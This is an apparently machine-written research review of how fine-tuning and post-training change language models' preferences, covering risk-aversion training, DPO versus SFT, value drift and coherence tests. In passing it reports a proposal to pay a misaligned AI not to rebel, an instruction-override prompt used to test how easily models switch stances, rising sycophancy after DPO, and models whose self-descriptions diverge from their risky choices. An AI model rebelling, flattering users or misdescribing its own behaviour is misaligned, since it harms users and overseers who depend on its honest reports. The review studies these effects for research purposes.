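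The counts can help distinguish a change in only the "A" or "B" answers from new preferences that carry over with less influence. In the first case, the model would name its old favourites 30 times and the new ones 14 times. In the second, it would name the new favourites 24 times and the old ones 16 times. With 80 questions, chance would rarely turn one of these patterns into the other. The 120 questions with an unchanged favourite provide a further check. The model should also do worse on these if it follows its preferences less closely, but not if the change is confined to one format.

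The bottom row could also describe a model whose utilities had become noisier. To check, researchers would simulate a Thurstonian agent with the newly fitted utilities. If the simulated agent's score fell by as much as the model's, noise would be enough to explain the drop. If the agent instead scored as well as before training, the preferences would have lost influence.

Fitted utilities contain errors, so some favourites will change whenever researchers refit the utilities, even if the model's preferences haven't changed. The model's open answers won't reflect these false changes, so counting such questions would make the new preferences seem not to have carried over. Researchers could fit the original model twice to see how often this happens, and include only questions on which the gap between the old and new favourites is clearly larger than the difference between the two fits. They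 should also select the questions before looking at the open answers.

A control for the training itself would also be useful. The researchers could train a second copy of the model the same way, but with its own original answers as the target. Its preferences should hardly change. If its score still fell by six points, the cause would be thousands of rounds of questions with one-letter answers, not the change in preferences. For example, the model might have started to give answers too short for the researchers to match to an option.

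Even the best result would concern only the preferences that a model expresses, not whether it would work harder for its new favourites.

### Whether anyone has repeated the experiment

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the citizen assembly experiment on a larger or newer model. The closest recent work is on ordinary post-training. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers models including Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but doesn't train a model towards an assembly's votes.

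The experiment would be especially worth rerunning on a stronger model. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested score above 60% on utility maximisation, whereas Llama-3.1-8B started at 36.6%. If chance is around 20%, Llama-3.1-8B started only about 17 points above it, so a training method that cut the influence of its preferences by a third would lower its score by less than six points. The same proportional cut would lower the score of a model that started at 60% by about 13 points, which is much easier to detect with a few hundred questions. A larger model would also start with a more consistent ranking, so researchers could be more confident about which of its favourites the training had changed.

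## Fine-tuning models to a chosen attitude to risk

Mazeika and colleagues could only estimate the citizen assembly's preferences from noisy votes. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained models towards attitudes to risk defined by exact formulas, so they could calculate the target answer to any gamble, including gambles the models had never seen. All their target functions assign higher utility to more money, so training towards them changes the shape of a model's utility function, and therefore how it ranks gambles, without changing how it ranks guaranteed sums.

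### Risk aversion as the shape of a curve

Suppose an agent can have either an even chance of $100 or $400, which is worth $250 on average, or a smaller sum for certain. A risk-averse agent will accept less than $250 to avoid the gamble. One common formula for this is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln x if γ = 1

Here x is the payout and γ is the strength of the aversion. With γ = 1, the gamble's expected utility is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 400 = ln 200, so the agent values the gamble at $200 and would rather have a sure $220. With γ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral and values the gamble at $250, and with γ = −5 it is risk-seeking and values the gamble at $356. The aversion is called "relative" because multiplying every payout by ten also multiplies the gamble's value by ten. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), adding $1,000 to every payout adds $1,000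 to the gamble's value.

Prospect theory treats payouts as gains or losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. An agent that follows it is typically cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss.

### Which functions fit the models before training

Wang and colleagues had six small open-weight models make thousands of choices between pairs of gambles. They fitted several families of utility function to each model's choices and tested the fits on new gambles.

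| Model | Type | Best-fitting function | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pre-trained only | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pre-trained only | CRRA | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | CRRA | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | specialised for mathematics | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled reasoning model | expo-power | 60.1% |

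They conclude that instruction-tuned models behave consistently with some standard utility functions, while pre-trained and "RLHF-aligned" models deviate from all of them. The RLHF-aligned models are presumably the last two in the table, but they don't mention human feedback when describing these models. The comparison between the two Qwen2.5-7B models is also doubtful, because their reported accuracies on the gambles behind the table are identical for every function except CRRA. The identical figures look like a copying error.

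The poor fits may be partly due to the fitting procedure. Economists use Epstein–Zin utility to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to delay. For a single gamble with no delay, it ranks options exactly as CRRA does with the same risk parameter (apart from a small constant that the researchers add for numerical stability). Epstein–Zin with a risk parameter of about 3.5 predicts about 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, so CRRA with γ = 3.5 should do the same, but the reported accuracy for CRRA is 55.8%. A likely reason is that at γ = 3.5 the utilities of payouts in the hundreds of dollars differ by only a few millionths, and the researchers assumed before fitting that language models don't respond to differences that small.

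An agent with a γ of 3.5 is strongly risk-averse and would value the even chance of $100 or $400 at only $130. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) give more direct evidence on alignment in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion across 50 models. The bad fit for the DeepSeek model doesn't seem typical of reasoning models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models choose between gambles more rationally than conversational models and are less affected by the order and framing of the options.

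### Training towards a formula

Telling a model to act as an aggressive trader or a cautious retiree changed its attitude to risk a lot. On a 13-question scale that financial planners use, the average score across the six models rose from 26 to 37 with aggressive prompts and fell to 19 with cautious ones. But a prompt like this can't specify a particular utility curve. Wang and colleagues also showed the models up to 40 examples of a target function's choices, but the models came no closer to the target's choices on new gambles, however many examples they saw.

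Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers generated pairs of gambles, used a target function with some random noise to choose between them, and trained the models to give the same one-letter answers. The table shows how often the trained models matched the target's choices on new gambles, averaged over the six models. The last column gives the accuracy of the true target function, which is below 100% because of the noise. The second column is calculated from the formulas. The prospect theory target has its reference point at $500, so both $100 and $400 count as losses and the target slightly favours gambling.

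| Target function | Value of an even chance of $100 or $400 | SFT | DPO | True function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 1 | $200 | 83.2% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| CRRA, γ = 0.71 | $214 | 83.7% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, γ = −5 | $356 | 87.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | $246 | 79.2% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| CARA, α = 2 | $176 | 80.0% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | $256 | 82.5% | 88.6% | 94.7% |

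DPO did better than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The four exceptions all involve Qwen models and CARA targets. Most of DPO's advantage comes from the three models based on Llama, where it averaged 91% and SFT averaged 77%. On the three Qwen models, DPO averaged 91% and SFT averaged 89%.

It's not clear that DPO is better at teaching a utility function. With one-letter answers, both methods adjust the odds of "A" against "B". If the target chooses A 70% of the time, SFT teaches the model to do the same, whereas DPO with typical settings pushes it to choose A almost always. Always choosing the likelier answer scores higher, even if both models have learned the same function. But this effect can lower SFT's score by at most the gap between the true function's accuracy and 100%. For CARA with α = 0.1, that gap is 1.3 points, so the effect explains at most 1.3 of the 12.7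 points by which SFT trails DPO.

The large gaps more likely arose because the models hadn't finished learning when SFT ended. This target is nearly risk-neutral, so choosing the option with the higher average payoff should match it nearly every time, yet after SFT the pre-trained Llama matched it on only 60% of gambles. The researchers used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO, and a rate that suits DPO may be too low for SFT.

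SFT has also outperformed DPO. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on small gambles and then offered it astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training, 70% after SFT and 52% after DPO. They used 1,000 worked answers for SFT but only 600 pairs for DPO, so the ranking of the two methods seems to depend on how researchers apply them.

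### A learned function or a learned answer pattern

Wang and colleagues' main test used new numbers, but the gambles came from the same generator as the training gambles and had the same wording. Each question offered two options with two payouts each, and every option was worth between $100 and $1,000 on average. The payouts were random, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but they could have learned a shortcut.

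With γ = −5, utility rises with the sixth power of the payout, so the option with the largest prize nearly always has the higher expected utility. Judging from the published recipe for the gambles, a model that always picked the largest prize would match this target more than nine times out of ten without weighing any probabilities. With γ = 1, a model that always picked the option with the higher average payout would match the target roughly four times in five when the two averages differ, which is close to what SFT achieved.

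The researchers also tested the DPO-trained models on four-option questions. Average accuracy was between 75% and 87%, depending on the target, compared with 25% for guessing, so the models had clearly learned more than when to say "A" or "B". But some of what they learned was still tied to the two-option format. For γ = −5, accuracy fell from 96.6% with two options to 82.5% with four, while the true function would still have been right 99.6% of the time. Four options leave more room for error, but picking the largest prize should have remained a good rule.

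One item on the financial planners' scale shows what full transfer would look like. It offers $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. An agent with γ = −5 would always take the last option. After training towards that target, the models' average score over the whole scale rose only from 26.0 to 29.5, about a third of the effect of the aggressive prompts. (Some of the other items are not gambles, so the target doesn't determine the highest possible score.)

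Researchers who want to use risk aversion as a safety measure have run much harder tests of whether it transfers beyond the training gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel. Developers can only afford to train with small gambles, so the risk aversion has to extend to enormous ones.

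Zhang and colleagues used a CARA target under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $38. Because the utility curve levels off, the gamble would never be worth more than $69, however large the prize. A model that had learned this function exactly would therefore keep choosing the safe option at any stakes. After training on prizes of up to $100, their best models did so about 70% of the time, up from 2% but well short of the target.

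Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, also removed the list of options and let the model divide a budget freely. Models trained with SFT or DPO often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. A risk-averse agent would hold some money back, so this is good evidence that the models had learned an answer pattern.

Dhoot and colleagues' own method avoids examples of the test format. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer open-ended questions the way a copy of itself would with that description in its prompt. On two Qwen models, the best versions trained this way made the choice that fit the target attitude in 90% and 95% of cases, averaged over four kinds of altered question, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on examples. On two Gemma models, training on examples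 worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious after character training. It turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, so it had apparently learned general caution but not the target utility curve.

A constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function may not describe some models even before fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. A CRRA agent would give up the same percentage at every scale. Researchers who fit a CRRA function to a model, or train a model to follow one, using payouts of a few hundred dollars therefore need to check whether it holds at other scales.

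### Coherence before and after training

Every target Wang and colleagues used is a rule that usually selects the option with the higher expected utility. This includes their version of prospect theory, which leaves out the full theory's distortion of probabilities. The training changes the shape of the model's utility function, but it also rewards the model for making choices that fit a utility function. It therefore trains for both particular preferences and coherence, whereas a penalty for violating an axiom would not specify the preferences.

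Fine-tuning seems to have created structure that some models' choices lacked. No fitted function predicted more than 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's original choices, but after DPO the model matched its targets on 88–98% of new gambles. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the original fits had problems. The experiment can't show what happens to structure when training changes preferences without rewarding consistency.

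*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* has what the citizen-assembly experiment lacked, the same coherence checks on one model before and after training. Its authors fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between assets according to

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is risk aversion. They trained one version with β = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and another with β = 0.0045. The first should prefer an 18% return with a standard deviation of 55% to a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and the second should prefer the reverse. Instead of example answers, the training gave the model the exact odds with which it should choose each option.

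| Measure | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted risk aversion β | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Sensitivity to differences in V | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Probability of a valid answer | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Equal treatment of identical assets | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
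| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both versions came very close to their targets on new pairs of assets. The paper states that each target lies within the 95% confidence interval, but by its own standard errors both targets fall just outside. Most of the coherence measures improved or hardly changed. In the nearly risk-neutral version, however, continuity fell, so the model responded less smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk. In the more risk-averse version, transitivity fell slightly, and adding an irrelevant third asset affected the model's choices more than before. With one training run per target, we can't tell whether the targets or chance caused these declines.

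Sensitivity, which measures how strongly a given difference in V affects the odds of choosing an asset, changed the most, rising about 18-fold in one version and 26-fold in the other. The original model's preferences were fairly consistent but weak, and training made them much stronger as well as less risk-averse.

A model can match a target's choices without learning the reasoning behind them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train two agents on choices generated from explicit utility functions in economic games. The agents behaved very differently from each other, much as intended. But both sometimes chose actions that were not the best given their stated beliefs about the other player, which an expected utility maximiser would not do.

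### From choices to self-description

Training on choices can also change how a model describes itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky economic decisions and then asked them about their attitude to risk. The models called themselves risk-seeking, although the training had included no self-descriptions, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Their new preferences evidently extended beyond the training format to questions that offered no gamble.

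Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the effect with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They asked the model questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All its answers matched its training, even when fine-tuning made only a minimal adjustment to a single layer. Adding one fixed vector to the original model's hidden states worked equally well. Vectors taken from a model trained to write insecure code produced risk-seeking self-descriptions only about 10% of the time, so the effect was specific to risk.

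The success of a single vector suggests that the model could describe its attitude to risk correctly without any access to how it chooses. Training may add something like the concept of risk to every hidden state, which would make the model both pick risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. One could test this by asking the fine-tuned model about other people's attitudes. If it called everyone risk-seeking, its description of itself would be weak evidence that it knows how it chooses.

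A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and a general association with one concept wouldn't give them a set of arbitrary numbers.

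The transfer can be limited to one subject. Wang and colleagues gave DPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B a questionnaire that asks how likely the respondent is to do things like bet a day's income at the races or ride a motorcycle without a helmet. The version trained with γ = −5 reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks, but the versions differed much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life.

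A model's description of its attitude to risk can also be changed separately from its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the hidden states of four models without fine-tuning them. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking or adventurous people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their behaviour in games of chance in any of 40 tests. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed their behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Combining both kinds of vector could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks. Fine-tuning on gambles may link self-description and behaviour more closely than these vectors do, but a fine-tuned model's description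 of its attitude to risk cannot replace tests of its choices.

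## Tracking expressed values through ordinary post-training

In the citizen-assembly and risk experiments, researchers trained a model towards a chosen set of preferences. Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant, usually has no such target. Developers apply SFT and then preference optimisation, mainly to make the model helpful and safe. The model's values can still change, as Ouyang and colleagues found for risk aversion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models throughout this process and measured the opinions in each copy's answers. They conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changes them afterwards, though their evidence for the first claim is stronger.

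### Measuring stances in free-form answers

The researchers took their questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, the death penalty and immigration. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers each question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then reads each answer and estimates the probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these probabilities:

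v(T, s) = average over questions x and answers y of p(s | x, y, T)

Here s is one of the three stances. Drift magnitude is the change in v over a stage of training. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before v comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. GPT-4o's classifications seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked its classifications of 100 answers and agreed with 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's classifications matched GPT-4o's for 93% of a sample of 25,000.

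Stances are closer to what users see than forced choices are, and they let a model stay neutral. But each question covers one topic, so the answers don't show how the model would trade one good off against another and can't reveal cyclic preferences. The averages also hide inconsistency. A model that always supports immigration on 25 questions and always opposes it on the other 25 gets the same score as one that picks a side at random every time.

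### What supervised fine-tuning changed

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned them on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Training took about 6,000 steps (three passes through 255,751 conversations, at 128 per step), and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so the shift was probably almost complete by the first copy. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

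These shifts match the stances in the training data. Among WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, so the match is good evidence that a model picks up stances from whatever examples it trains on.

It is less clear that the model's preferences changed. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. Llama-3-3B may therefore have learned mainly to decline such questions. GPT-4o similarly chose "No preference" between countries but still favoured some when it had to choose. Base models also often fail to answer questions, so some of the early shift may come from learning to respond like an assistant.

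### What preference optimisation changed

The next stage used DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, penalises the model for moving too far from the SFT model. SimPO trains on pairs of answers, as DPO does, but it does not compare the model with the SFT model, and it uses a fixed target margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers first used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular datasets with about 61,000 pairs each. They then built a dataset in which the two answers in each pair clearly disagreed, by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a given value and once opposing it. In one version the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3-3B on immigration after SFT on WildChat.

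| Preference data | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Constructed, support preferred | support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | neutral | +1 | −51 | −12 |
| | oppose | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Constructed, oppose preferred | support | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| | neutral | −6 | −40 | +5 |
| | oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |

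Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no" drift with the popular datasets. Their plots for abortion fit that description, but SimPO produced an 18-point shift on immigration, almost half the size of the SFT shift, and raised support on climate change by 27 points.

The paper attributes the small shifts to a small value gap, which is the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the two answers take nearly the same stance and differ in style or length. If both answers support immigration, making one more likely and the other less likely does little to change the model's stance. The constructed pairs have a much larger gap.

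The DPO results fit this explanation well, since support for immigration rose by 2 points with UltraFeedback and by 53 with the constructed data. The PPO and SimPO results don't fit it, because both methods raised support more with UltraFeedback than with constructed data that preferred support. One reason may be that UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, so training took over six times as many steps. The constructed data also differ from the popular datasets in that the preferred answer always takes the same side. A dataset with large gaps in both directions might leave the average stance unchanged.

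### Comparing the algorithms

The researchers attribute the differences between algorithms to the algorithms' objectives, saying that PPO's penalty keeps the model close to its SFT values and that SimPO stops changing the model once it reaches its margin. But they trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. The higher rate lets each step change the model much more, which could explain much of DPO's larger effect.

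PPO also moved values a lot after SFT on Alpaca. When the constructed data marked opposing answers as preferred, PPO raised the opposing share by an average of 36 points across the 11 topics, compared with 27 for DPO. (The reported Alpaca figures are identical for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B, so at least one set is probably a copying error.) After SFT on WildChat, PPO raised Llama-3-3B's opposing share by only 5 points. The difference may be because PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. A model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral seldom writes an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly.

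Bhatia and colleagues also report that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours but moves the model only part of the way towards stances it doesn't. This holds for Qwen3-4B after WildChat, where support rose by an average of 44 points when DPO trained the model towards support, and opposition rose by 23 when DPO trained it towards opposition. In Llama-3-3B, opposition rose more than support, by an average of 49 points compared with 42. On five topics, including abortion and the death penalty, its opposing share rose by more than 50 points, so opposition must have become its main stance.

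### Resetting a preference or adding to it

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* gives a clearer comparison of SFT and DPO, because it uses the same survey questions for both and controls the mix of opinions in the data. One experiment trained 11 copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans. The copies ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle, while DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it had started.

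The two objectives predict this result. Suppose a fraction q of the examples for a question favour answer A and the rest favour B. SFT has the lowest loss when the model picks A with probability q, whatever it did before. DPO has the lowest loss when

change in log-odds of A against B = (1/β) ln(q/(1 − q))

where β is a setting that controls how strongly DPO ties the model to its starting point. If q is one half, the right-hand side is zero and the best policy is to stay put. If the model starts out choosing A 99% of the time and β is 0.1, about 61% of the pairs have to favour B to bring it back to even. In the experiment, too, strongly partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing examples. So DPO can preserve a model's values even when the value gap is large, provided that the pairs pull in both directions.

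Models that express the same values can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which a measure of their final stance alone would miss. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, this changed 39% of the Democratic answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage, 14% if it had already leaned Democratic, and 2% if it had leaned Republican.

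Preference optimisation with ordinary data can also change behaviour that isn't reflected in a model's stances on political topics. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what a user says, more than doubled in the open model OLMo-3-7B during DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. In 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. Training only on these pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

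The direction of change also varies between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to put the personal preference first, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

### Coherence in base and post-trained models

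None of these studies tests whether a model's choices are consistent with one another or follow from its preferences. Two other studies compare the coherence of base and post-trained versions of the same model, and their results at first appear to conflict.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better than the original. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Models then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other gift, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that gift, so the share of choices that go to the ladder should never fall from one step to the next:

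p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The table shows how often this held for GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, before and after post-training. It also shows how closely the shares fit a curve that only rises or only falls (1 is a perfect fit), and how often their trend was statistically significant.

| Version of GLM-4.5 | No reversals | Fit to one-directional curve | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |
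| Post-trained, reasoning off | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% |
| Post-trained, reasoning on | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% |

By the first measure, post-training made the model far more coherent. By the other two, the base model already responded to better and worse outcomes at least as reliably as the post-trained versions. The measures probably disagree because the researchers scored the models differently. They scored the base model by its probabilities, so a dip from 0.52 to 0.51 counts as a reversal. The post-trained versions gave 20 answers per pair with sampling randomness turned off, so most of their shares would be close to 0 or 1. A model that prefers a cure for cancer to every generator on the ladder gets a row of zeros, which passes because it contains no reversals, even though it shows no sensitivity to quality. Scoring both versions by their probabilities would be a fairer test.

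Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found violations of transitivity only in post-trained (chat) models. They gave base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75, in six formats. They tested whether each model's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether some mixture of consistent rankings could explain them. Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 were of chat models, seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and ten were tests of the mixture of rankings.

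The base models never failed the mixture test, but they could have passed it without coherent preferences, because less decisive models have fewer chances to fail. A model that chooses at random passes easily, since it behaves as if it drew a new ranking at random each time. A model that always picks the first gamble also passes, because the researchers combined both orders. They report that the mixture described the base models' choices best, as we would expect if the models chose in either of these ways.

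Both results could therefore arise because post-training mainly makes choices more decisive. This would raise a model's score on the ladders and expose it to more failures on the gambles, even if the order of its preferences stayed the same. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on asset choices had a similar effect, raising the model's sensitivity to differences in value much more than its transitivity.

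Ordinary post-training also leaves a large gap between what models believe and what they choose. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests six instruction-tuned Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on decisions with stated payoffs. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions differed from the action their own stated beliefs implied, and larger models did little better. Further SFT aimed at this problem reduced these mismatches in every model. Because the comparison doesn't include base models, we can't tell whether the original instruction tuning narrowed or widened the gap.
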